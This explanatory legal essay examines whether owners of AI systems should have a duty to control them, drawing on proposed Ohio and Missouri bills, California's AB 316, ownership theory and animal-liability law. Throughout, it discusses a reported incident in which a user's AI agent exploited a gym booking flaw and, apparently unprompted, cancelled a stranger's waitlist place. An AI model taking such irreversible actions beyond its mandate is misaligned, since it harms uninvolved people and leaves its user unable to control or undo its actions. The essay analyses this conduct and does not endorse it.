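# How treating AI systems as owned property shapes the duty to control them

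## Ownership, control and liability when the thing owned is an AI system

In most legal systems an AI system is a thing, not a person. People and companies can own it, sell it or rent it out, but it owes no duties and pays no damages, so anyone it harms has to find a person to hold responsible. An old and simple answer is the owner. Michalski (2018) wrote in *How to Sue a Robot* that robots are currently property and that a robot's victim has to sue its owner. For some dangerous things, lawmakers also require someone to act before anything goes wrong. People who keep dangerous dogs must keep them in, and people who run cars must maintain the brakes. A *control obligation* is a duty to supervise, restrain, correct or switch off a thing before it does harm.

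Some legislators now want to require the owners of AI systems to control them. This assumes that the owner can be identified, which is hard when the software runs partly on one company's servers and partly on a customer's laptop.

### The booking case

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man in Melbourne had asked his AI agent to get him into a popular fitness class. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems, such as websites. The man had set up his agent with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging apps, calendars and websites, and ran it on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* recounts that the agent found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The man, who was fourth on a waiting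 list, asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first customer's place, which moved him up to third. He told it to undo the change. It could not, because the booking software let customers remove one another from the list but not add one another. He then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

The break-in is only alleged, because almost all of this account comes from the user, including the agent's messages that the ABC quoted. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, dates the events to April and adds that the user has since deleted his own blog post about them and declined an interview. He also works in the business of selling AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism for that reason. The booking-software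 company told the ABC it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to publish advice the next day, but its notice, ASD (2026), attributes the events to the ABC.

The accounts also differ on the order of events, which a court would care about. The Next Web puts the cancellation before the user's question about the waiting list, as a test that the agent ran unprompted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and the BBC put the question first. If the cancellation came first, the user had asked only for a class by then. But if the question came first, the security researcher Florian Roth has a fair point that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue, so a user who asked for it was inviting something irregular.

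Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom the ABC consulted, listed who might be liable: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Delaney did not say which of them owned the agent, and identifying the owner would not rule out any of the others.

### The layers of an AI system and who holds them

Sources use the word "owner" for different parties in such cases. The OECD's AI incident database entry *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, calls the user the agent's owner. Mondaq's *Who is responsible for AI mistakes?*, a note on Australian law, starts from the same premise as Michalski, that nobody can sue the AI, and concludes that the likely target is the company with proprietary ownership of the software. In the booking case,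 Mondaq's usage would make the software company the owner instead of the user. Some AI bills, including one in Ohio, define "owner" broadly enough to include people who control a system.

The confusion comes from how these systems are built. "The AI" that removed the customer consisted of at least six layers held by different parties.

| Layer | Who held it in the booking case | What the holder could do about the agent |
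|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Anthropic | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Hardware | Anthropic or its cloud suppliers for the model; normally the user for OpenClaw | Stop serving the model; switch off the device |
| Running copy | Divided between the remote servers and the user's device | Either side could end the session |
| Instructions and tools | OpenClaw's programmers wrote the tool; the user chose the task and the access | Build in an approval step; take the access away |
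| Accounts | The user, as a customer of Anthropic and of the gym | The user could disconnect them; either company could suspend its own |
| Outputs, here messages and bookings | The user | Very little, once the cancellation had gone through |

OpenClaw is open source and runs on the user's own device (Willison, 2026), but the model runs on Anthropic's service. To choose each step, OpenClaw sent text to that service and turned the reply into an action on the gym's site. The user could stop the agent at any moment but could not change the model's tendency to look for loopholes. Anthropic could change that tendency, at least in principle, but had no particular reason to know that the agent was dealing with a gym in Melbourne.

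A developer can also distribute a model by giving others a copy of its weights. According to a law firm's commentary on the image generator Stable Diffusion (Taylor Wessing, 2026), the model's weights entered the United Kingdom only with the downloadable version; for the web version, they stayed on servers abroad. Two people may therefore use what looks like the same model while only the one who downloaded it possesses the weights. That person can run them without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the developer cannot shut them off.

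### Licence, title and the unsettled status of weights

Title is legal ownership of a thing. A licence is permission to use something another person owns, and a subscription is a contract for a service. The user in the booking case presumably had title to his laptop or phone. He had an open-source licence for OpenClaw, which let him run and alter the program but did not give him the copyright. For Claude, he had only access to a service. Most people who talk about "my AI" are in the same position, and they would be surprised to be held liable under a statute that applies to owners.

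In April 2026, the month of the alleged break-in, Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of the cost of serving them, which showed how little a subscriber controls. Anthropic did not need to own anyone's agent to do this, because it controlled the service the agents depended on.

Contracts can also shift risk in the opposite direction. Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, lawyers writing on Australian practice, observe that AI vendors' standard terms often try to place the risk on the end user. Vendors can argue that this gives customers a reason to use the product responsibly. No Australian court has yet tested these clauses, which may breach the rules on unfair contract terms. If courts enforce them, a customer who neither owns the model's weights nor has access to them could bear the losses caused by the model's behaviour. But such a clause binds only the customer who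 accepted it, so a third party such as the removed gym-goer is still free to sue anyone.

Even the developer's ownership of a model's weights is less secure than it appears, because weights are a file of numbers that someone can copy without depriving anybody of the original. Developers therefore rely on secrecy, copyright and contract. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* argues that the weights of leading models comfortably qualify as trade secrets in the United States. Federal law there protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that protection. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues instead that neither copyright nor trade secret law fits weights well, which leaves contract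 as the main protection.

The recent court rulings address a related question, whether a model's weights can be an unlawful copy of somebody else's work. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected that claim in a case the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The judge held, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights neither store the photographs nor amount to an infringing copy of them. Within days a Munich court ruled that a model whose parameters have memorised a work does reproduce that work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the conflict between the two rulings. The Munich court took the matter up again on 31 July 2026 in a case about the music generator Suno, according to *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026). Getty obtained permission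 to appeal the London ruling in December 2025 from a judge who thought the case could have consequences for intangible articles such as software generally (Tobitt, 2025). *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the appeal as pending.

None of these rulings decides who has title to a set of weights. They matter for control because, on the Munich court's view, a rights holder who neither built nor runs a model may obtain an injunction against its use. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* notes that data-protection regulators face a similar question about whether weights are personal data, and finds "no wide consensus as to what model weights represent". If a legislature writes "the owner of an AI system" into a statute, a court will have to settle these questions before applying it.

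### Honoré's incidents of ownership

Lawyers have a standard tool for taking ownership apart. The Oxford jurist A. M. Honoré, whom Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, introduces as an authority on ownership, legal causation and Roman law, published the essay "Ownership" in 1961. In it Honoré lists eleven "incidents", the elements that together make up full ownership in a mature legal system:

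- the right to possess the thing
- the right to use it
- the right to manage it, which means deciding who else may use it and how
- the right to the income from it
- the right to the capital, which includes the power to sell, consume or destroy it
- security against having it taken away
- transmissibility, the power to pass it on to successors
- absence of term, meaning that the interest has no fixed end date
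- the prohibition of harmful use
- liability to execution, meaning that creditors can have the thing seized for the owner's debts
- residuarity, meaning that when a lesser interest such as a lease runs out, the rights return to the owner

Honoré thought that having every item on the list is enough to make somebody an owner, but that a person can lack one or two and still be one. Philosophers disagree about how unified such a list is. On the "bundle theory", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, property is whatever set of entitlements the law happens to grant. Other theorists hold that full ownership has a stable core across countries, above all for land and movable objects. The bundle theory fits AI better, if only because nobody yet holds anything like that core over an AI system.

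The user in the booking case could use Claude, manage it within limits and benefit from it, but he could not sell or destroy the model. His rights lasted only as long as his account and then returned to Anthropic. By Honoré's list, Anthropic is much closer to being the owner, but it was the user who decided to let an agent act on a gym's website.

Honoré's list includes burdens as well as rights. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, a later article that rereads Honoré with the help of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, argues that the "bundle of rights" also contains duties and liabilities. One of the burdens, the prohibition of harmful use, gives only limited support for a duty to control AI systems. Honoré's examples concern what owners do with their things. A man may, for example, drive his car as he likes, but not into his neighbour. The prohibition would cover a user who ordered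 an agent to delete a stranger's booking. It fits badly where the user asked for a class and the agent chose the means, because the complaint is then that the user failed to restrain the agent. A duty to restrain must come from another source, such as animal law, where legislators and judges have imposed one.

The gap between ownership and control seldom causes trouble with a dog or a car. The family that bought a dog usually also houses it, controls it and enjoys its company, so a rule that makes the owner responsible will nearly always reach somebody who can act. For exceptions such as a kennelled dog or a hired car, the law uses the concept of a *keeper*, a person who has a thing in their charge and answers for it with or without title. French law similarly looks to custody of a thing. This approach is harder to apply to AI because a hired car passes from the hire company to the driver,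 whereas an AI agent can remain under the partial control of its developer, its software supplier and its user all at once.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw a bolder conclusion from the idea that these bundles can be taken apart. They expect a future in which people own some AI systems while similar ones operate on their own, and they propose that societies assign specific rights and responsibilities to particular kinds of system as needed. Michalski, who compared robots with employees, children, animals and subsidiaries, among others, also doubts that any single existing model will do. A legislature can attach a duty to one element of the bundle, such as the power to switch a system off, without first settling who holds the rest or accepting legal personality for machines.

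### Paying after harm and acting before it

Most of the law that now applies to AI systems concerns payment after the event, and it comes in a few basic forms.

*Negligence* is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of it, and caused harm as a result that a reasonable person would have foreseen. *Strict liability* requires no proof of carelessness, but the claimant must still prove that the thing caused the harm and, under some rules, that it was defective or dangerous. *Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another person's wrong because of their relationship. For example, an employer may have to pay for harm caused by a delivery driver's careless driving.

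Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability are all difficult to apply in the booking case. A negligence claim against the user would depend on whether it was careless to give the agent access to a live booking system without checking its steps. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes two defences a maker could raise: that it could not reasonably have foreseen the damage, or that the system's unexpected action broke the chain of causation. The first defence gets weaker with every published incident. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for its article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, and in Delaney's words, "Software is not a legal person." A court would have to treat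 the agent as if it were an employee before the doctrine could apply.

Businesses are more exposed to liability than private users. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. A private user's liability depends largely, as Delaney said, on what he authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

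None of these rules orders anyone to supervise an agent. They can still produce supervision, by way of the defendant's wallet. Suppose a user expects to pay for any harm that an agent does. The harm would cost *L*, and a precaution that costs *B* would lower its probability from *p* to *q*. The user comes out ahead by taking the precaution whenever

*B* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose an approval step takes five dollars' worth of time and cuts the risk of a 1,000-dollar loss from two per cent to one per cent. It is worth having because it saves ten dollars on average. Under strict liability, the user makes this calculation because they bear the whole loss. Under negligence, a court may make it afterwards and find the user careless for not taking a cheap and effective precaution. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing and controls in this way, much as it has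 in computer security.

Liability encourages care only if somebody is likely to sue. Nobody appears to have told the customer who lost the place on the waiting list, and a customer who did not know about the wrong would not sue over it. In that case, the expected payment was close to zero under any liability rule, which left almost no incentive to take care.

A regulator can enforce a control obligation even if no one has come to harm, because the breach is the failure to supervise. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine companies that do not disclose certain AI interactions. By contrast, the EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 2026, helps people claim compensation once a defective product has injured them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a human review and approve an agent's actions, as a control obligation might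 require, but this advice is not binding. A court might still use it one day as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Requiring precautions in advance means specifying them before anyone knows what will go wrong, and a rule that demanded human approval of every step would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Liability leaves the choice of precaution to the person who may know the system best. But that person may not be the owner, and an owner who pays damages may be unable to do anything to prevent the next incident.

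The bills on AI ownership, and the older law on animals, vehicles, products and agency from which their supporters can borrow, differ on three points. The first is who bears the duty: the holder of title, the person in charge of the thing, its maker, or the one for whom it acts. The second is what that person must do, and whether the rule requires it before harm occurs or only imposes liability afterwards. The third is when the duty ends. The duty to control a dog might end when the dog is sold or dies. For the agent in the booking case, the duty might have ended when the user deleted OpenClaw, when his account lapsed, or when Anthropic retired the model, and each of those dates would release a different person.

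## Bills that require an AI system's owner to control it

Ohio House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced on 23 September 2025, would make an AI system's "owner" responsible for the harm it does and require the owner to keep it under control. These clauses got less attention than one that would forbid people to marry AI systems, although they would affect far more people. Ohio has not passed the bill, and similar bills in Missouri have failed. A California law already in force deals with the same worry without mentioning owners.

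### Ohio House Bill 469, clause by clause

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* begins by declaring AI systems nonsentient and denying them legal personhood. An AI system may not marry, serve as a company's officer or director, or own property. The bill instead attributes anything the system generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Different people may develop, deploy and operate a system, so if an agent made money by trading shares, its developer and its user could each claim to be that person.

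The clause on harm makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it. The clause does not mention carelessness, so a court could read it as imposing strict liability. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions causes the harm. They are not liable for misuse by a user or owner unless somebody proves negligence or a design defect.

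The bill requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system whose outputs could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. It does not define "proper". The duty applies before any harm occurs, but the bill provides for enforcement only through liability, stating that inadequate supervision "may constitute negligence or another applicable basis of liability". It provides for no regulator, and no fine for an owner whose poor supervision causes no harm. Another clause directs developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritise safety and adds that risk assessments "may be required", without naming anyone who could require them.

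A company does not reduce its liability by calling its system "aligned", meaning roughly that the system pursues the goals its makers intended. Owners must show that the system's safety features and risk controls match the harm it could do. Owners or developers must notify the authorities after an incident involving significant injury, death or major property damage. The booking case would have fallen far below that threshold.

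A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary owes, but courts sometimes disregard the separation between them, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Under HB 469, a court could do this only if the claimant showed that somebody deliberately left the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, that a corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself from liability.

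### Who counts as an owner

HB 469 defines an owner as any person or company that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". The definition doesn't mention legal title, so someone who operates a system is its owner even if they have no property right in it. A company that holds all the rights but leaves everything to a licensee might not qualify as an owner.

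If the booking case had happened in Ohio with this bill in force, at least three parties would have counted as owners. Anthropic created Claude and controlled the service, OpenClaw's programmers created the tool, and the user deployed and operated the agent. A cloud company that could stop serving the model arguably exercised authority over it too. Each owner would have owed the same duty of oversight, because the bill does not rank the owners or divide the work among them.

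Taken literally, that duty would require the user to control a model he could not alter, and OpenClaw's programmers to oversee a program running on a stranger's device. A sensible judge would probably read "proper" to mean proper for that party. But the judge would then be dividing the duty according to what each party could control, and the word "owner" would not help with that.

The definition also weakens the protection for developers. Everyone who creates an AI system is an owner, so a developer shielded from a customer's misuse under one clause might be responsible for it as an owner under another. The outcome depends on whether the words "who directed or employed the AI" limit both "owner" and "user" or only "user". Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), written by the legislature's staff for legislators, does not settle this. It omits those words and describes harm as the responsibility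 of the user or owner, while its opening summary mentions only users. The limits on holding parent companies liable have a similar gap, because a parent that controls an AI system is itself an owner and a claimant could presumably sue it directly.

It is also unclear when the duty ends. A person who stops operating a system is no longer its operator, but a developer remains the one who created it. If "creates" covers past creation, a developer that has published a model's weights must still control every copy, even if it can no longer switch them off. A rule based on legal title would at least have let the duty pass to a buyer.

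The bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that nobody specifically programmed. That definition fits the hardest part of the booking case, where an agent chooses to cancel a stranger's place, but Strohacker notes that the bill never uses the term after defining it.

### Missouri's versions

Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act dates from 25 February 2025, seven months before Ohio's bill, and died that May (BillTrack50, 2025). It returned for the 2026 session as the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1769*, which has the same definition of "owner" as Ohio's bill and nearly the same duty of oversight. Missouri's bill is harder on parent companies. Under Ohio's bill they are not liable by default, whereas under Missouri's, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" on much the same three grounds.

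A House committee then combined HB 1769 with a sister bill, HB 1746, and rewrote the text. The *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* keeps the definition of "owner" word for word but attaches it to "deployer", although the official summary, *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, describes the definition as removed. The same people would still have owed the duty, and developers would have owed it too. This suggests the committee did not think the duty had much to do with property.

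The committee also allowed a developer or deployer to demonstrate proper oversight by following state standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, or by following the framework itself where Missouri had no standards. Doing so would also protect a negligent company from punitive damages. The rewrite's definition of "developer" excluded people who release software free under an approved open-source licence, but the exclusion may be of little use because anyone who "creates" a system still counted as a deployer. Read literally, one clause provides that a developer's wrongdoing does not make the developer liable, which appears to be a drafting mistake.

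The Missouri Senate worked on its own bill, sponsored by Senator Joe Nicola. The committee's version, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, kept the term "owner" and added "operator", meaning whoever directly uses, runs or supervises a system. It required both to maintain "reasonable and documented" oversight in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It also provided that nobody could avoid liability by blaming the harm solely on emergent behaviour.

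### What has become law

No state appears to have enacted a duty for owners to control their AI systems. The related laws that have passed deal with personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that, according to FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification*, excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The law firm Orrick's summary agrees and mentions no duty for owners.

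| Measure | Who would have to keep control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | "Owners", including creators, deployers and operators | Not passed; last recorded in a House committee |
| Missouri HB 1769, combined with HB 1746 | "Owners", renamed "deployers", with developers added | Died when the 2026 session ended |
| Missouri SB 1012, Senate committee version | "Owners" and "operators" | Passed the Senate in amended form on 6 May 2026; a House committee rejected it on 12 May |
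| Tennessee's personhood law | Nobody | In force |
| California AB 316 | Nobody; it removes a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |

*House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) lists three hearings on Ohio's bill in October and November 2025, with their witnesses. The bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to the legislature's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (Ohio Senate). In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules. A bill that has not passed when the two-year session ends must start again.

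Missouri's combined House bill received a favourable report by nine votes to none on 30 March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Ungovr, a tracker of state law, attributes the bill's later failure to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI to the federal government, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. The defeat of SB 1012 (dated in FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*) is weak evidence of what legislators thought of the owner's duty. The committee that unanimously rejected it had earlier backed the House version by ten votes to none. By the time of the rejection, the Columbia Missourian reported, SB 1012 also contained rules on elections, health care and companion chatbots.

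Lawmakers in other states are still interested in denying AI legal personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, though Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law that would prevent AI from being used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

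### The sponsor's case and the objections

Claggett mainly argues that a human being must always answer in court. Courts judge people, and Claggett worries that courts are not ready for systems that imitate people convincingly. In Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Claggett says that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified that the bill closes a loophole that would let a company deploy an AI system and then blame the system for the harm.

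A company already cannot shift liability onto its software, so the loophole is smaller than this suggests. The company can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and HB 469 allows that defence against the duty of oversight, which covers only "foreseeable risk". The bill's clause on harm would rule out the defence only if courts read the clause as imposing strict liability.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies, objected first to the definition of AI, which it said could take in "any data-driven or rules-based software". Cory Scott, who directs a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University and otherwise thought the bill commendable, agreed that the definition would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the wording, and Missouri's House committee replaced the same definition with one from federal law. TechNet made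 a similar complaint about a Louisiana bill on software makers' duty of care. New Louisiana's *Responses re*, which supports that bill, argues that a broad definition does little damage because a claimant must still prove that carelessness caused foreseeable harm. This argument works for HB 469's duty of oversight, but less well for its clause on harm, which does not require carelessness.

TechNet's second objection was that the liability clauses pose "an existential risk" to developers and are unnecessary because product liability law already covers defective design. Scott disagreed, saying that software generally falls outside product liability because it is not tangible property. But Scott also thought that extending product liability to software would be a significant burden for any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, and asked for an exemption for them.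 Claggett replied that companies whose software is correct would not be blamed when somebody misuses it. The clause on developers provides this protection, but the definition of "owner" puts it in doubt, so the bill's text would need to change before developers could rely on Claggett's assurance.

Scott also found the instruction to prioritise safety too abstract and preferred to make companies disclose how they had modelled risks. Missouri's reference to the NIST framework was one way to make such a duty more definite. The Louisiana supporters worry that under that approach a company might do only what is on the checklist, even where a reasonable person would do more. They would let a court treat compliance as strong but not conclusive evidence of care.

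The trade association NetChoice (2026) objected to Missouri's SB 1012 on different grounds, arguing that its clause on labels such as "aligned" discourages investment in safety because a company that does the work faces the same liability as one that does nothing. This misreads the clause, at least in the Senate committee's version. The clause gives owners no credit for the label but calls for documented testing and risk controls, which a company that had invested in alignment could supply. NetChoice argues more convincingly that the broad definitions of "owner" and "developer" could make companies liable for behaviour they could not predict or control.

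The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argues in *Married to the Wrong Idea* that Ohio's HB 469 could invalidate smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets automatically and may have no single owner. The bill refuses to recognise an AI system as the legal holder of property, but that does not void every transaction a program makes. Finding "the person responsible" for such a program could still be very difficult. The group also fears that companies would collect more data about users to prove that they control their AI systems, although records of a company's own tests would provide some of that proof.

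In the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026), one opponent of HB 1769 objected in writing that courts already decide fault and when to pierce the corporate veil, and that legislators should not do it for them. Under the bill, a court "may" pierce the veil, so the judge still makes that decision. The objection is stronger against the clause that assigns responsibility for harm in advance.

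Removing the declaration that AI is nonsentient would not affect any of this. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, point out that the law denies animals personhood without deciding whether they have feelings.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has a narrower aim. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website. Like the EU's duties on providers and deployers, the rule depends on what the defendant did, whether or not they own the system. In the booking case, Anthropic, OpenClaw's programmers and the user would all have been barred from arguing that the agent cancelled the place on its own initiative.

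AB 316 removes one defence without creating liability. The customer who lost the place would still have to prove a claim under some other rule, such as negligence. The user could still reply that he had taken reasonable care or had no reason to expect the agent to interfere with other people's bookings. The law also does not require anyone to supervise an agent, limit its access or switch it off, though it may encourage these precautions by making lawsuits harder to defend.

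Srinivasan identifies another gap, which appears when several companies' agents work together. One company's agent may pass part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, without any person choosing that combination. AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. Each might argue that another company's system caused the harm, which is different from arguing that its own system acted autonomously. The law also does not settle how to divide the damages if all three contributed.

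Srinivasan proposes that legislators choose a rule for assigning liability when agents from several companies contribute to a loss. They could make each company liable for the whole loss, divide it according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise. Srinivasan would also require a record of every handover between agents and a reliable way to trace each agent to its developer. Without such records, a court would have no evidence for dividing the blame.

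## Animal law: the duties of owners and keepers

Ohio's bill deals with property that can do harm through its own behaviour. Animals are property of this kind too, and English and American judges spent centuries working out who should pay when somebody's dog, bull or tiger did harm that nobody intended. Their answer depended on the species and on what the keeper knew about the individual animal. Researchers have proposed similar rules for robots and AI systems since at least 2009.

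### Wild species and tame ones

Under the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions, a person who keeps a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, meaning they must pay however well they guarded it. The keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable only if they knew that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency. Lawyers call this the *scienter* rule, after the Latin for "knowingly". Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, gives the example of a farmer's pet, Fang, that kills two of a neighbour's chickens. If Fang is a wolf, the farmer pays even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang is a Chihuahua, the neighbour may get nothing without evidence that the dog had been violent before. Keepers often learn of the danger only from the first bite, so lawyers sometimes speak of "one free bite". The phrase exaggerates a little, because the first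 victim can still sue a careless keeper for negligence.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, defended the rule in a 1967 report that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021). It argued that somebody who knowingly keeps a savage Alsatian creates a special risk, just as the keeper of a tiger does, and that the dog is also a kind of trap because strangers do not expect it to be dangerous. This argument explains why a keeper who knows of the danger should be liable better than it explains why one who does not know should be exempt, since any dog might bite. The most likely reason for the exemption is the burden that liability would place on pet owners. Nearly all the harm that tigers do is foreseeable, so liability for the rest adds little to their keepers' burden, whereas much of the harm that pets do comes without warning.

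### The Animals Act 1971

Parliament replaced these rules for England and Wales with the *Animals Act 1971*, which keeps both tracks. Under the Act, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it does. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Nicholls explained that precautions are no defence and that the keeper need not even realise the animal is dangerous. The keeper escapes liability only if the victim was wholly to blame, had voluntarily accepted the risk or, subject to conditions, was trespassing. None of these defences would have helped in the booking case, where the customer who lost the place had done nothing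 wrong.

For every other species, the claimant must prove three things:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood came from a characteristic that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of the characteristic.

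A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. If the owner or possessor is a child under 16, the head of the child's household is a keeper too. An animal can therefore have several keepers at once. The horse in *Ford* belonged to a polo player, but the groom it injured sued the man who ran the yard where it lived, and he accepted that he was a keeper. Ohio's definition of "owner" covers a similar mix of people.

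The 1971 Act only makes keepers liable after harm has occurred. To control the risk beforehand, Parliament passed a separate law, the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, which requires keepers to have a licence. A local authority may not grant one unless it is satisfied that the applicant is suitable, that the licence would not be contrary to the public interest on grounds such as safety or nuisance, and that the applicant will keep the animal properly. The applicant pays a fee meant to cover the authority's costs. Anyone borrowing a control obligation from animal law should therefore consider licensing as well as the better-known liability rules.

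### When normal behaviour is dangerous

One night in August 1996, three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley broke out of their field in Devon after something, never identified, frightened them badly. They pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a main road, where one collided with Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected his claim that the Henleys had fenced the field carelessly, so he could win only under the strict rule.

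Frightened horses normally bolt, and the National Archives' *Bodey v Hall* recounts that earlier Court of Appeal judgments had disagreed about whether a keeper is strictly liable for behaviour that is normal for the species in the circumstances. The House of Lords held the Henleys liable by three votes to two, according to the Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*. Horses do not usually bolt unless something alarms them enough, and the majority treated this as a characteristic found only "in particular circumstances". Lord Nicholls saw a policy argument for placing the risk on people who choose to keep an animal they know to be dangerous at times, and another for expecting everyone to accept the ordinary risks of common animals. He left that choice to Parliament and decided the case on the statute's wording.

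Oddly, the wording could exempt the keeper of a permanently dangerous animal of a domesticated species from strict liability while leaving the keeper of an occasionally dangerous one liable. Lord Nicholls illustrated this with a cow, in a passage quoted in the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*. A cow that stumbles and falls on someone is likely to do severe damage. But all cows are heavy all the time, so the danger may not come from a characteristic that is unusual or appears only in particular circumstances.

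Courts have since had to decide what a keeper must know. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held, in a passage reproduced in *Welsh v Stokes and Another*, that a keeper who knows how horses in general behave in certain circumstances does not need to know anything more about the individual horse. The Court of Appeal limited this rule in *Ford*, where the horse reared and fell on the groom, probably because of a catastrophic heart problem. The keeper conceded that he would have been liable if the horse had reared out of disobedience, since he knew that horses do that. But experienced riders did not know that a horse might rear because of a catastrophic internal injury, and the court ruled against the groom, holding that a theoretical possibility was not knowledge.

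Claimants can also struggle to prove what made the animal react. In a case reported in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025), the judge found only that a horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, before it swerved and its rider fell. That claim failed too. The judge remarked that other judges and academics had been criticising this part of the Act for fifty years, which is a reason to be careful about copying its wording into a law on AI.

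### American, German and French rules

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, also treats wild animals differently from other animals. Under the sections reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an "owner or possessor" is strictly liable for physical harm by a wild animal. For other animals, the owner or possessor is strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. "Reason to know" covers some people who missed an obvious warning. But a horse that bolts in fear is behaving normally, so Mirvahedy might well have lost under this rule.

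German and French law rely less on the species. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper strictly liable for harm to people or property, but a keeper whose domestic animal serves their occupation, business or livelihood can escape liability by proving reasonable care. A family is therefore more strictly liable for its pet than a farmer is for a cow. Applied to AI, this rule would treat the private user in the booking case more strictly than a company using the same agent for its business. That is hard to justify when the company is more likely to have staff who can supervise the agent.

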